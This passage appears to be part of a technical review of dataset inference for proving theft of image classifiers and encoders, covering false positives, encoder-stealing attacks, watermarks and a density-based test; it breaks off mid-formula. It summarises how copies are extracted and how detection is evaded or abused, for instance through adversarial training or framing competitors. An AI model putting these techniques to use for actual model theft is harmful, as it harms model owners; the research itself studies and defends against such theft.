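Maini and colleagues argued that the results would be convincing without the control, because the test compares two groups of images on the same suspect model and so does not depend on a second model for reference. This holds only if a model trained on neither group would respond similarly to both. Even a perfect control would not have been enough to confirm the promised error rate. If a test flags none of n independent models as stolen, an owner can be 95 percent sure that its false positive rate is below roughly 3/n, so it would take about 300 independent models to support a rate of 1 percent.

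### Why random noise usually beat the gradient search

Blind Walk gave the larger Δμ for a stolen model in nine of the table's 12 comparisons, even though MinGD uses more information and finds the nearest boundary more accurately. The three exceptions were on CIFAR100, for the two query thefts and zero-shot distillation.

Maini and colleagues' explanation starts from adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Researchers had known since 2013 that these exist even for images in a model's own training set. Training may push the "dog" region far from a photograph of a cat on average but leave a few narrow pockets close by in which the model still answers "dog". MinGD is designed to find the nearest pocket, so it gives a short distance even if the boundary is far away in nearly every other direction, and it may do so for private and held-out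 images alike. A random walk will almost always miss the pockets. Thirty walks therefore give roughly the average distance to the boundary, which Maini and colleagues think carries more evidence of training than the shortest distance does.

They add two smaller reasons: gradient searches are prone to numerical instability, and MinGD has to reach one particular class at a time, while Blind Walk stops at any wrong class.

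They offer all this as a conjecture and did not test it separately. The exceptions on CIFAR100 suggest that the conjecture is incomplete, because there the worst-case distances provided more evidence than the average ones. An owner with access to the weights therefore loses nothing by running both methods, provided they correct for having run two tests.

### A thief who took part of the data

A competitor may have mixed some of the owner's data with their own. Maini and colleagues studied this case on SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They used SVHN's training set as the owner's private data and its test set as the held-out data. They trained the suspect models on SVHN's further set of "extra" images plus some fraction of the private ones.

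| Share of the private set used by the suspect | Δμ with 10 revealed images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.172 | 0.308 |
| 30% | 0.499 | 0.0079 |
| 50% | 0.514 | 0.0058 |
| 70% | 0.576 | 0.0025 |
| 100% | 0.566 | 0.0035 |

The test flagged every model that had used private images, and with 50 revealed images the p-value was about 0.001 for each. The model in the first row is a better control than the CIFAR controls because it was trained on neither the owner's private images nor the held-out ones. The test did not flag it, and its p-value rose as the owner revealed more images, as it should for a model that was not stolen.

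The effect grows very little with the overlap, although Maini and colleagues read the table as showing that it does grow. Nearly all the increase comes between 0 and 30 percent, and the figure for 100 percent is slightly lower than that for 70 percent.

This is odd if the test detects traces of individual images. If the owner picks ten images at random from the private training set and the suspect trained on 30 percent of that set, on average only three of the ten were in the suspect's training data, and the other seven should look like held-out images. The effect should then be roughly 30 percent of the effect at full overlap, or about 0.17, but the measured value is 0.499. The paper does not specify whether the owner drew from the whole private set or only from the shared part. If the owner drew only from the shared part, the result is not odd. Otherwise, training on some of the private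 images must have raised the scores of the rest. The test would then be responding partly to what images from the same source have in common, which a competitor can learn without taking anything from the owner.

Maini and colleagues also tested a cruder kind of extraction on SVHN. They sent the victim model images of random noise and trained a copy on its answers. The copy classified 90.2 percent of the real test digits correctly, and with ten private images the owner detected it with a Δμ of 0.475 and a p-value of about 0.01. The same method did not produce a useful copy on CIFAR10 or CIFAR100, which are harder tasks.

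The effects on SVHN were generally smaller. The victim model reached only 0.950, about half its CIFAR10 value, and the six standard thefts fell between 0.450 and 0.581. The difference between models that trained on the private images and models that only queried the victim model was clear on CIFAR100 but nearly disappeared on SVHN.

### ImageNet

Maini and colleagues also ran the test on ImageNet, to check whether it depends on the heavy memorisation that small datasets such as CIFAR and SVHN encourage. They used three pre-trained models, treating a Wide ResNet-50-2 as the victim and AlexNet and Inception V3 as suspects that had trained on stolen data. The three models have quite different architectures and came from separate training runs, so they share no weights.

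Maini and colleagues fitted the regressor to Blind Walk distances from the victim model, a Wide ResNet, computed on ImageNet's training and validation images. They then tested each suspect model on ten training images. The victim model had a Δμ of 1.868 (p about 10⁻³⁴), Inception V3 had 1.085 (p about 10⁻⁵) and AlexNet had 0.790 (p about 10⁻³). The regressor therefore transferred to architectures it had not been fitted on, and the test worked at the scale of ImageNet.

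This experiment covers only the case in which the thief takes the whole training set. Maini and colleagues did not test theft by query on ImageNet. They explained that no earlier work had shown it to be effective at that scale, since it needs too many queries to be practical. This gap matters because theft by query was the hardest case for Blind Walk on CIFAR100.

The ImageNet experiment had no control either. All three models had trained on ImageNet, so the experiment could not show whether the test would wrongly flag a model that had not. To rule out that the validation images were harder for any classifier, Maini and colleagues would have needed a fourth model that could recognise the same thousand classes without having trained on ImageNet's images.

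## 2022 to 2023: innocent models flagged and stolen models missed

Two research groups soon built the kind of control that the ImageNet experiment lacked, using CIFAR10, and the test declared these innocent models stolen.

### Two halves of CIFAR10

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features*, randomly split CIFAR10's 50,000 training images into two halves. They trained a ResNet on one half and a VGG, an older image classifier, on the other, then ran dataset inference on each model as the suspect with the other as the victim. Neither model was copied from the other, but the test flagged both as stolen, with p-values of 10⁻⁷ for the ResNet and 10⁻⁵ for the VGG. A VGG trained on a noisier version of its half was also flagged, with a p-value of 10⁻⁴.

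Szyller and Asokan (2022) found the same problem while testing how dataset inference combines with other protections in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*. Their innocent model got a p-value of 10⁻¹². They and two co-authors then made the split the main experiment of the robustness paper, using the official 2021 code and changing only how the data was divided. The victim trained on half A, which has 25,000 images, and an honest competitor trained on half B. CIFAR10's 10,000 test images remained the held-out data, and the owner fitted the regressor on them and on half A. A third model, trained on the test images, reproduced the 2021 control.

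The table gives Szyller and colleagues' averages over five runs with ten private images.

| Model under test | CIFAR10 accuracy | Δμ | p-value | CIFAR100 accuracy | Δμ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim (half A) | 87% | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 65% | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Competitor (half B) | 87% | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 66% | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Control as in 2021 | 64% | −0.29 | 0.46 | 51% | −0.37 | 0.67 |

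On CIFAR10, the honest competitor's effect is 70 percent as large as the victim's. The competitor's p-value kept falling as the owner went from revealing 10 private images to 100, which strengthened the false evidence of theft. On CIFAR100, the competitor's effect is only 18 percent of the victim's, and the p-value is near the threshold. If these p-values are harmonic means over many draws, as in 2021, an owner who runs the test once with ten images would often get an inconclusive answer on CIFAR100. The CIFAR10 result doesn't depend on how the p-values are combined, because an effect of 1.14 is large on a scale that ends at 2.

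The last row shows how the 2021 control hid the problem. A model that has seen neither group of images scores 1.14 on CIFAR10, when it should score about zero. That control had been trained on the held-out images, which lowered its Δμ to −0.29 and happened to cancel the bias a control should reveal.

Li and colleagues describe the MinGD form of the test, while Szyller and colleagues used only Blind Walk, so the problem is probably not limited to one way of measuring distance.

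### Where the false signal could come from

This result is surprising because the competitor's model was trained on neither half A nor the test images. The t-test compares these two groups of images on a single suspect model. If both groups are random draws from the same source, the model should behave similarly on them, and at α = 0.01 the test should flag it about once in a hundred tries. Something other than training on half A must therefore separate the groups.

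Li and colleagues think that models trained on similar data learn similar features. That would explain why the competitor's margins resemble the victim's, but not why the competitor's margins would be larger on half A than on test images, since the competitor had seen neither.

The regressor could also be responsible, because the owner trains it to tell these two groups apart. An easy photograph lies far from the boundary in most models, so if the regressor has learned quirks of particular photographs on the victim model, some of them will carry over to the competitor's. But a two-layer network with 30 inputs has little capacity to learn such quirks. The remaining explanations are a difference between CIFAR10's training and test images, which would be surprising at this size because they come from the same collection, and a step in the procedure that handles the two files differently.

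Splitting the data into three parts would help to explain the competitor's high Δμ. The victim and the competitor would each train on one part, and the third would replace the test images as held-out data. If the competitor's Δμ fell to zero, the cause would be the choice of held-out images, and an owner could fix the problem by setting aside some of their own data before training. If Δμ stayed high, the cause would be the regressor.

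### Repairs that did not work

Szyller and colleagues tried two changes to the regressor on CIFAR10. They first supposed that it had overfitted to the test images, so they added 10,000 of the competitor's images to the public group and fitted it again. (A real owner would not normally have a competitor's data.) The competitor's Δμ fell from 1.14 to 0.83, with a p-value of 10⁻¹¹, but the victim's also fell, to 1.34. They then supposed that the regressor was too simple and replaced it with a four-layer network, trained with dropout to limit overfitting. This gave a Δμ of 1.30 for the victim and 0.84 for the competitor, with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. After either change, the competitor's Δμ was still more than 60 percent of the victim's.

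In the split experiment the victim always scores higher than the competitor, but *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that demanding a larger Δμ would not separate stolen models from independent ones. The paper, by the same four researchers and one more, reports the effect, as a normalised percentage, for a set of independent models and for copies that the researchers extracted by fine-tuning. On CIFAR10 the highest independent model reached 90.0 and the lowest copy 72.8. The figures were 76.5 and 62.6 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and 20.0 and 8.2 on a collection of faces. Because the two groups overlap, no threshold can separate them. However, "independent" here means separately trained for the same task, so some of these models may have shared training data with the victim, and dataset inference is supposed to flag models that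 did.

Li and colleagues stopped relying on the traces that ordinary training leaves. They repaint a few of the owner's training images in a distinctive artistic style, keep the correct labels, and train a classifier to recognise models that have learned the style. A competitor who trained on similar photographs would have no reason to teach its model that style. But the style is again a mark that the owner has to add before releasing the model.

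### How many points the linear model needs

Szyller and colleagues also revisited the linear classifier. Maini and colleagues had proved that, for this classifier, the test almost never errs when the owner reveals all m private points. Suppose the owner reveals only k of them, along with k held-out points.

With D noise dimensions of variance σ², an independent model's margins have variance mDσ⁴, so the difference between two averages of k margins has variance 2mDσ⁴/k. The owner accuses when this difference exceeds the halfway threshold, Dσ²/2. Dividing the threshold by the standard deviation, σ²√(2mD/k), gives the probability of a false positive:

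1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m))).

This value appears as a lower bound in the theorem but as an approximate equality in the derivation. When k = m, m cancels and the expression becomes 1 − Φ(√D/(2√2)), the error in the 2021 theorem. In the 2021 example, where m = 50,000 and D = 900, revealing ten points gives an error of 1 − Φ(0.15), or 0.44, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The halfway threshold gives equal weight to false positives and missed thefts, but the 2021 definition requires the owner to keep false positives below α. To meet that limit, the owner must raise the threshold, and will then miss thefts. The last column below shows the remaining detection rate for the same example.

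| Private points revealed | False positives, halfway threshold | Stolen models caught if false positives stay at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 0.75 |
| 2,400 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| 50,000 | about 10⁻²⁶ | almost 1 |

The formula shows that ten points carry almost no information about a linear model. The owner's choice of threshold determines whether the test tends to flag innocent models or miss stolen ones. The formula can't explain the CIFAR10 result, where the false signal grew stronger as the owner revealed more points.

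A larger D makes a false positive less likely, but under the two conditions of Szyller and colleagues' lemma, a weak signal and a minimum of noise, it also lowers the classifier's accuracy. They set D = 10 to keep accuracy high. With 50,000 training points, the chance of a false positive is then 0.31, even if the owner reveals 10,000 of them.

These conditions are more restrictive than the paper's example suggests. The example has 500 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, a setting the paper considers close to CIFAR10, and it comes with accuracy ceilings of 62 percent for D = 1,000 and 99.9 percent for D = 10. But those ceilings are calculated with the smallest noise that the lemma allows, and the example's noise has 14 times that variance. The classifier is right on a new point with probability Φ(m|u|²/(σ²√(mD))), where u is the signal. With the example's noise, this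 formula gives at most 51 percent and 59 percent. A classifier under those conditions is hardly worth stealing at any D. The false-positive formula, however, needs neither condition and holds for the whole linear model.

### The theorem for deep networks

For deep networks Szyller and colleagues start from a generalisation bound, a guarantee that a model's performance on its training set is close to its performance on new data. They use one that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro published in 2018. It concerns the share of points whose margin is below some value γ. With high probability, the share in the training set and the share in the whole distribution differ by at most a constant times

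ε = √( (B²d²h·ln(dh)·P·S + ln(dm/δ)) / (γ²m) ).

Here d is the number of layers, h the largest number of units in a layer, B the greatest length of an input, and δ the allowed probability of failure. P is the product, over all layers, of the square of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. S is the sum, over all layers, of a measure of how widely each layer spreads its weights, and is at least d.

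If ε were small, a model would have nearly the same margins on its training points as on new ones, and dataset inference would have no signal to detect. For networks of practical size, ε is far too large to show this. With ten layers of 1,000 units and 50,000 training images, ε is about 9.6 even for the most favourable weights, because no margin can exceed √2·B·√P. A difference between two shares can never exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible difference.

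Their Theorem 3.4 goes further, covering two networks of the same structure, one trained on the victim's data and one on independent data from the same distribution. With probability at least one half, their expected margins differ by at most ε, for any positive ε. The theorem has no condition on the amount of training data, so read literally, it would apply to two networks trained on one photograph each. The proof treats both networks as the same network with small random changes to its weights, then makes the changes small enough that the margins can't move far. Networks that start from different random weights and learn from different images don't arise in this way, so the proof assumes most of its conclusion.

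Even if a competitor's model had margins similar to the victim's, that alone would not produce false accusations. Szyller and colleagues infer that false positives occur with probability at least one half because they take dataset inference to distinguish the margins of two models. It actually compares two groups of points, private and held-out, on one model. If the competitor's margins match the victim's at every point, both models get the same verdict, which is an accusation if the victim's margins differ between the two groups. But if the bound that Szyller and colleagues start from were tight, the victim's margins would not differ, and the test would flag no models, including stolen ones. The case for false positives rests on the split experiments, which are much stronger evidence than the theorem.

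### Thieves who train for robustness

The test can also miss a real theft. Adversarial training is a common way to make a classifier resist small malicious changes to its inputs. It trains the classifier on images altered to fool it, which also changes the distances that Blind Walk measures. Szyller and colleagues had a thief adversarially train a model with the victim's architecture on the victim's entire private training set. They chose this case as the hardest to hide because the copy shares both its data and its architecture with the victim.

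| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training | Δμ of the robust copy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 92% | 86% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR100 | 73% | 60% | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The victim model's own Δμ was about 1.6 on both datasets. Letting Blind Walk take up to four times as many steps did not restore the signal.

Evading detection this way lowers the model's accuracy by 6 points on CIFAR10 and 13 on CIFAR100. A thief might accept the first loss, but the second removes much of the model's value, which is roughly the trade-off that Maini and colleagues had predicted. Szyller and colleagues point out that newer forms of adversarial training reduce accuracy less, and that a thief with more data could fine-tune the copy afterwards to recover some accuracy. But fine-tuning might also restore part of the evidence. They expect the same evasion to work for a thief who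 extracts the model through queries, but they tested only a thief who has the data. Someone who copies the weights and has no suitable data cannot use this method directly.

Szyller and Asokan had earlier applied adversarial training to the victim's own model and run dataset inference on it, and the p-value stayed below 10⁻³⁰ on CIFAR10. The distances in a robust model can therefore still separate private from held-out images. Dataset inference may have failed in the theft experiment because the owner had fitted the regressor on an ordinary model and applied it to a robust one, where all the distances are different. An owner might do better by training a robust model of their own and fitting a second regressor on it.

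They also tested differential privacy, which Maini and colleagues had expected dataset inference to survive. At ε = 3 (the privacy parameter, unrelated to the ε above), the p-value was again below 10⁻³⁰, although the CIFAR10 model's accuracy had dropped to 38 percent. This agrees with the prediction, but the test gives tiny p-values on CIFAR10 even for a model that never saw the private images, so a tiny p-value is poor evidence that traces of those images survived.

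### The price in private data

In the linear example, an owner has to reveal about 2,400 points, nearly 5 percent of the training set, to keep both error rates near 1 percent. This is a poor estimate for image owners, because real networks gave strong signals with ten images. On CIFAR10, revealing more would not have protected the competitor. Even ten records can be too many if they are medical or insurance files, and Szyller and colleagues note that the law requires owners in such fields to minimise disclosure.

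Oblivious inference might solve this problem. In this family of cryptographic protocols, the owner sends inputs in protected form and the service computes an answer without learning what they were. But the suspect would have to install the software, and a thief has no reason to do so.

An arbitrator who holds a copy of the suspect model could run the test privately. Li and colleagues imagine an official institute where companies register a digital fingerprint of each commercial model's file. In a dispute, its staff would demand the file that matches the fingerprint. *MOVE* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of their paper, suggests testing the model through its public service first and turning to the institute afterwards. Szyller and colleagues expect owners to follow the same order because lawsuits are expensive. They worry that a false positive at the first stage could lead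 an owner to spend heavily on suing an innocent company.

### An owner who cheats

Liu and colleagues found that a dishonest owner could easily frame a competitor. The accuser alters the supposedly private images slightly, so that they lie further from the decision boundary of the accuser's own model. Such alterations tend to have the same effect on other models trained for the same task, so the test can wrongly flag the competitor's model as stolen. The accuser doesn't need access to the competitor's model, and can prepare and timestamp the evidence before that model exists.

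The normalised effect was between 98.6 and 100 percent on every independent CIFAR10 and ImageNet model tested, and 99.9 percent on Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service. Having the arbitrator generate the evidence doesn't help, because the accuser can alter the training set in advance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the arbitrator train several independent models and reject any claim that would mark all of them as stolen. The same check would have caught the honest mistake on CIFAR10 if the arbitrator had comparable data to train on.

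### What speaks for the 2021 test

Szyller and colleagues argue that competitors can have private data from the same distribution, since two firms may buy synthetic data from one vendor or model the same narrow field. An owner also can't dismiss this case as artificial, because the 2021 paper includes it. Maini and colleagues set themselves the harder problem in which "the dataset distribution may be the same", and their formal game draws independent models from that distribution.

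The better defence is that the test does not flag every innocent model. In the 2021 experiment on house numbers, it did not flag a model trained only on the dataset's extra images. Liu and colleagues ran the honest version of the test on Rekognition, with a victim model trained on a public collection of celebrity faces, and got an effect of 0.0. Li and colleagues and Szyller's group separately found false positives on CIFAR10, so those are well established, but it is not well established how often false positives occur on other data.

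In their paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, Szyller and colleagues still call dataset inference promising for owners whose data definitely has a unique distribution. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* had already extended the method to encoders in 2022, keeping the premise that an independent model responds similarly to private and held-out data.

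## 2022: stolen encoders and why the classifier test does not work on them

Unlike a classifier, which returns a label, an encoder turns an input into a vector of numbers called a representation. The vector might have 2,048 numbers that mean nothing individually, but similar pictures get vectors that point in similar directions. A customer with a few labelled photographs can therefore train a small classifier on the vectors, often a single linear layer, instead of training a large network on pixels. Researchers call the customer's problem a downstream task, and one encoder can serve many such tasks.

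### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled data by taking the training signal from the data itself. Contrastive learning is a common form. SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, makes two altered views of each image in a batch by randomly cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring it. It then adjusts the encoder so that two views of the same image get similar vectors and views of different images get dissimilar ones.

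During training, a small extra network called the projection head turns each representation into a second vector, z. For two views i and j of the same image, the loss is

ℓ = −log( exp(s(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s(z_i, z_k)/τ) ).

Here s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The sum runs over every other view in the batch, and τ is a constant called the temperature. For example, a batch of two images has four views. With τ = 0.5, if the matching view has a similarity of 0.9 and the other two have 0.1 and −0.2, the loss is 0.27. If the matching view's similarity falls to 0.3, the loss rises to 0.71. After training, the company normally discards the head and keeps the encoder.

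OpenAI trained its encoder CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text, which took 432 hours on 592 graphics processors according to *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022). Few customers could pay for training at this scale, so companies such as OpenAI, Cohere and Clarifai sold access to their encoders. The customer sent an input and got a vector back, for which Clarifai charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries.

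### Copying an encoder through its interface

A thief copies an encoder much as they would a classifier, but trains the copy to return the victim's vectors instead of its labels. The images they send to the victim need not resemble its training data. The simplest training objective is the squared error, the average squared difference between the numbers in the victim's vectors and those in the copy's.

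Squared error treats each image separately. *Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) proposed a contrastive objective, Cont-Steal, which pulls the copy's vector for an image towards the victim's vector for the same image and pushes it away from both models' vectors for other images. In one experiment, the victim encoder was trained on CIFAR10 and the thief queried it with STL10, another collection of small photographs. The copy's downstream accuracy on STL10 was 71.4 percent with Cont-Steal and 45.7 percent with squared error.

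Contrastive training also reduces the number of queries needed to steal the victim's encoder. The encoder returns nearly the same vector for an image and for altered versions of it, so a thief can query each image once and reuse the answer for all its altered versions. Liu and colleagues' StolenEncoder attack copied an encoder trained on CIFAR10 this way, using 2,500 ImageNet images. On German traffic signs, the copy reached 79.2 percent accuracy, against 80.7 percent for the original. Querying every altered version separately took 252,500 queries and gave 79.1 percent.

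Encoders also reveal more per query than classifiers do. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) compared a thief who received vectors from a CIFAR10 encoder with one who received only labels from a classifier built on it. On CIFAR10, the copy trained on vectors reached 75.5 percent accuracy and the copy trained on labels reached 66.9 percent. On SVHN, a collection of house-number images, the gap was wider, at 69.6 and 38.1 percent, presumably because CIFAR10 labels contain little information about digits.

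### How good the copies were

In their largest experiment, Dziedzic and colleagues attacked a public encoder trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images with SimSiam, which is related to SimCLR but needs no dissimilar pairs. The table gives the downstream accuracy, in percent, of copies trained with a contrastive loss on ImageNet queries.

| Encoder | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) |
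|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 90.3 | 71.5 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 91.9 |
| Copy, 50,000 queries | 65.2 | 35.1 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 88.5 |
| Copy, 100,000 queries | 68.1 | 38.9 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 89.0 |
| Copy, 200,000 queries | 79.0 | 53.4 | 81.2 | 48.3 | 90.5 |
| Copy, 250,000 queries | 80.0 | 57.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.2 |

With 200,000 queries, one for every six images in the victim's training set, the copy came within two points of the victim's accuracy on clothes but was 18 points behind on CIFAR100. The SVHN figures vary so much that a single number in this table is not very reliable. Copying was closer on a smaller scale. When a thief used 9,000 queries to copy a CIFAR10 encoder trained on 50,000 images, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 was only about two points below the original's 79.0 percent.

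Other groups attacked commercial-scale encoders:

- StolenEncoder copied Clarifai's paid encoder with 5,000 queries, which cost $16. On four downstream tasks the copy was never more than three points less accurate than the original. Training and testing the same four classifiers through the paid service cost $931.60.
- It also copied CLIP's image encoder with 113,000 images and 54 hours on one graphics processor. The classifiers built on the copy kept at least 93 percent of the original accuracy.
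- Cong, He and Zhang (2022), in *SSLGuard*, estimated that training one ImageNet encoder cost $5,714 at cloud prices and copying it cost $64. The copy matched the original on STL10 (94.6 percent against 94.8), but the thief had queried with STL10 photographs. On CIFAR10 it reached 76.9 percent against 85.5.

Digits, clothes, house numbers and traffic signs are narrow tests of a model like CLIP, so these results may make the copy look better than it is. A thief could also have trained their own encoder on the same images without querying anyone. An encoder trained this way scored 71.4 percent in the traffic-sign experiment, so stealing added about eight points. Even so, a copy this cheap is a serious threat to a company whose product is the encoder.

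### What owners could do in 2022

A provider can degrade the vectors it returns by adding noise, rounding the numbers or setting the small ones to zero. This tends to hurt customers as much as thieves. When Sha and colleagues added heavy noise, the copy's accuracy fell from 72.9 to 41.0 percent, but the accuracy of a classifier using the original encoder fell from 73.4 to 9.8 percent. Rounding did little against either attack.

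Watermarks had to be adapted for encoders, because classifier watermarks usually rely on a planted class, which an encoder doesn't have. Sha and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in an encoder so that a downstream classifier would misclassify any image containing the trigger. On CIFAR10, the trigger worked 99.8 percent of the time on the marked encoder but 13.0 percent on the stolen copy, close to the 9.5 percent for a clean encoder.

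SSLGuard is a watermark designed to survive this kind of copying. The owner chooses a secret vector of 256 numbers and 100 images, and covers 35 percent of each image with a trigger pattern. They fine-tune the trained encoder together with a small decoder network, so that the decoder turns the encoder's vectors for these images into something close to the secret vector. At the same time, they train a "shadow" copy to imitate a thief's, and adjust the trigger and decoder until the mark shows up in the shadow copy too. To test a suspect model, the owner runs the 100 images through it and then through the decoder. If more than half of the outputs have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the secret vector, the owner declares the model stolen. The similarity between two random directions in 256 dimensions averages about 0 with a standard deviation of 1/16, so the threshold is eight standard deviations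 above what chance would produce.

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a simpler mark. They trained an encoder along with a small network that guesses from the representation whether an image has been rotated by less or more than 180 degrees. On stolen copies trained without rotation, the network was right 54 to 64 percent of the time, against about 50 percent for an independent encoder. When the owner pooled many images, this difference gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. However, predicting rotations is a known way to train encoders without labels, so a competitor who used it could produce an encoder with the same mark without stealing anything.

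With both schemes, the owner must act before anyone steals the encoder. To add the rotation mark, the owner must train the encoder with the extra network from the start or retrain it. SSLGuard needs only fine-tuning, but an owner who has already released an unmarked encoder cannot add the mark to copies of it. The owner must also keep the images, decoder and secret vector private for years.

In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023), Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues objected that any proof of theft comes too late, since the thief already has the model. Their defense adds more noise to a customer's vectors as those vectors cover more of the representation space, because a customer with one downstream task needs only a small part of it. This may stop some thefts, but it doesn't help an owner prove one that has already happened.

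### Why the 2021 test does not carry over

Dataset inference needs no watermark, but its Blind Walk and MinGD tests both measure how far an image must change before the model's label changes. An encoder outputs no labels, only vectors that shift gradually as the image changes, so neither test has a label change to measure.

An owner could train a classifier on top of the suspect encoder and measure distances to the classifier's boundary. That boundary would depend heavily on the labelled images and classes the owner picked, so the distances would partly reflect those choices. If the thief sells a finished classifier built on the stolen encoder, the owner could run Blind Walk on it, but the boundary would separate the classes in the thief's task. An owner whose private photographs show animals would learn little from how a traffic-sign classifier labels them.

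A more basic problem is that the 2021 test depends on overfitting, and encoders overfit less than classifiers. Contrastive training crops and recolours each image differently on every pass, so the encoder rarely receives the same pixels twice, and it has no labels to memorise. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* cites earlier findings that encoders trained with heavy augmentation generalise better than supervised models. Encoders still keep some traces of their training images. Sha and colleagues cite earlier membership inference attacks that worked on contrastive encoders.

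### The loss-based test

Dziedzic and colleagues first tried the training loss as the most direct replacement for the prediction margin. Training lowers the loss on the private images, so a stolen encoder should have a lower loss on them than on held-out images. The owner passes equal numbers of private and public images through the suspect encoder, then through the projection head saved from the victim's training, and computes a score for each image. A one-sided t-test checks whether the private images score lower. Dziedzic and colleagues call the score a loss in the main text but describe it in the results as the distance between an image and its altered versions. The two are closely related, since a contrastive loss falls when altered versions of the same image get similar vectors.

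The table shows the results for encoders and for supervised ImageNet models. A positive Δμ with a small p-value means the private images fit better. The queries are presumably the images sent during the test, because nobody could steal an ImageNet model with 64 queries.

| Model | Queries | Δμ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN encoder | 100 | −0.17 | 0.99 |
| SVHN encoder | 10,000 | −0.005 | 0.79 |
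| ImageNet encoder | 64 | −0.005 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet encoder | 1,024 | −0.02 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, supervised | 32 | 0.71 | 0.028 |
| ImageNet, supervised (two runs) | 64 | 1.06 and 0.89 | 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ |
| ImageNet, supervised | 128 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet, supervised (two runs) | 256 | −0.44 and −0.12 | 0.99 and 0.81 |

None of the four encoder tests was close to significant, and all four effects had the wrong sign. The results list no stealing attack, so the tested models appear to have trained directly on the private images. If so, this failure is more serious than failing to detect a stolen copy, because a copy made through queries is unlikely to contain more information about the private data than the victim model does.

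Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that the signal is much weaker for encoders than for supervised models, and suggest that heavier augmentation is the reason. The encoder rows fit this conclusion, but the supervised rows support it poorly. The supervised effect disappears at 256 queries, while a real difference between the groups should become clearer with more images. Tests on smaller supervised models were also mixed, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.03 on SVHN and 0.99 on CIFAR10.

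The ImageNet encoder's result with 1,024 queries is odd in another way, because its t statistic was −34. The private images fitted worse than the public ones by far more than chance allows, but a one-sided test gives p = 1.0 and the owner sees only an inconclusive result. The two groups may have differed in something other than training, or the test may have counted ten altered versions of each image as ten independent measurements, which would exaggerate the statistic. Either way, the experiment shows that this score fails, but it doesn't show that encoders keep no trace of their training data.

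The saved head is also a weak point because it is built for the victim's 2,048 numbers in the victim's order. An independent encoder arranges its numbers differently, so the head's scores for it mean little. A thief could make a copy's scores equally meaningless by shuffling the order, which would not inconvenience customers.

### Comparing vectors directly

The same researchers also measured the distance between a suspect's vectors and the victim's on the victim's training images. For comparison, they measured a model that had copied nothing but had the same architecture and training data as the victim, with a different random start. With 50,000 queries to a CIFAR10 encoder, a copy trained with squared error was at a distance of 14.6, against 34.1 for the comparison model. A copy trained with a contrastive loss was at 40, further away than the comparison model. This is probably because a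 contrastive loss based on cosine similarity constrains only the directions of the vectors, not their lengths. A thief can therefore hide a copy from this measure by choosing a suitable loss.

Fine-tuning can also hide the theft. Sha and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between a copy's vectors and the victim's fell from 0.393 to 0.00 after fine-tuning on a downstream task, the same as for an independent encoder. They present this as a failure of dataset inference, but they measured only how similar the two models' outputs were, not whether the copy's outputs still differed between the private images and others.

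Even if a stolen encoder's outputs stayed similar to the victim's, that similarity would be the wrong evidence for dataset inference. The comparison model had trained on the victim's private images, so a test for knowledge of that data should flag it, even though its vectors were far from the victim's. An owner needs to compare private with held-out images inside one suspect encoder, as in 2021, but with a measure that uses more of the representation than a single loss value. Later in 2022, *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* proposed such a measure, based on the density of the encoder's outputs. The paper had eight authors, including the five researchers behind the failed test.

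## 2022: a test for encoders based on the density of their outputs

An encoder's vectors are points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a density is a function that measures how crowded the points are at any location. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, which Dziedzic's group presented at NeurIPS in 2022, relies on encoders arranging their training images slightly differently from other images of the same kind. A density fitted to some of the private images should therefore fit the remaining private images better than held-out ones. If an encoder learned nothing from the private images, directly or through queries, the density should fit both groups equally well.

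### Fitting a density to the suspect's outputs

The test needs the private images, some held-out images and the suspect encoder, but not the victim's encoder. The arbitrator splits the private images (or a large sample of them) into one part for fitting and one for testing, and then takes four steps.

1. Pass the fitting part through the suspect encoder and fit a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors that come out.
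2. Pass the testing part and the held-out images through the same encoder, and compute the logarithm of the density that the mixture assigns to each vector.
3. Average these log-likelihoods within each group. The effect size Δμ is the private average minus the held-out average.
4. Run a one-sided t-test. The null hypothesis is that the private average is no higher than the held-out one. A p-value below 0.05 means that the arbitrator declares the encoder stolen, and anything else is inconclusive.

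A Gaussian mixture model describes a density as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped clouds:

p(h) = Σ_k π_k · N(h; μ_k, Σ_k).

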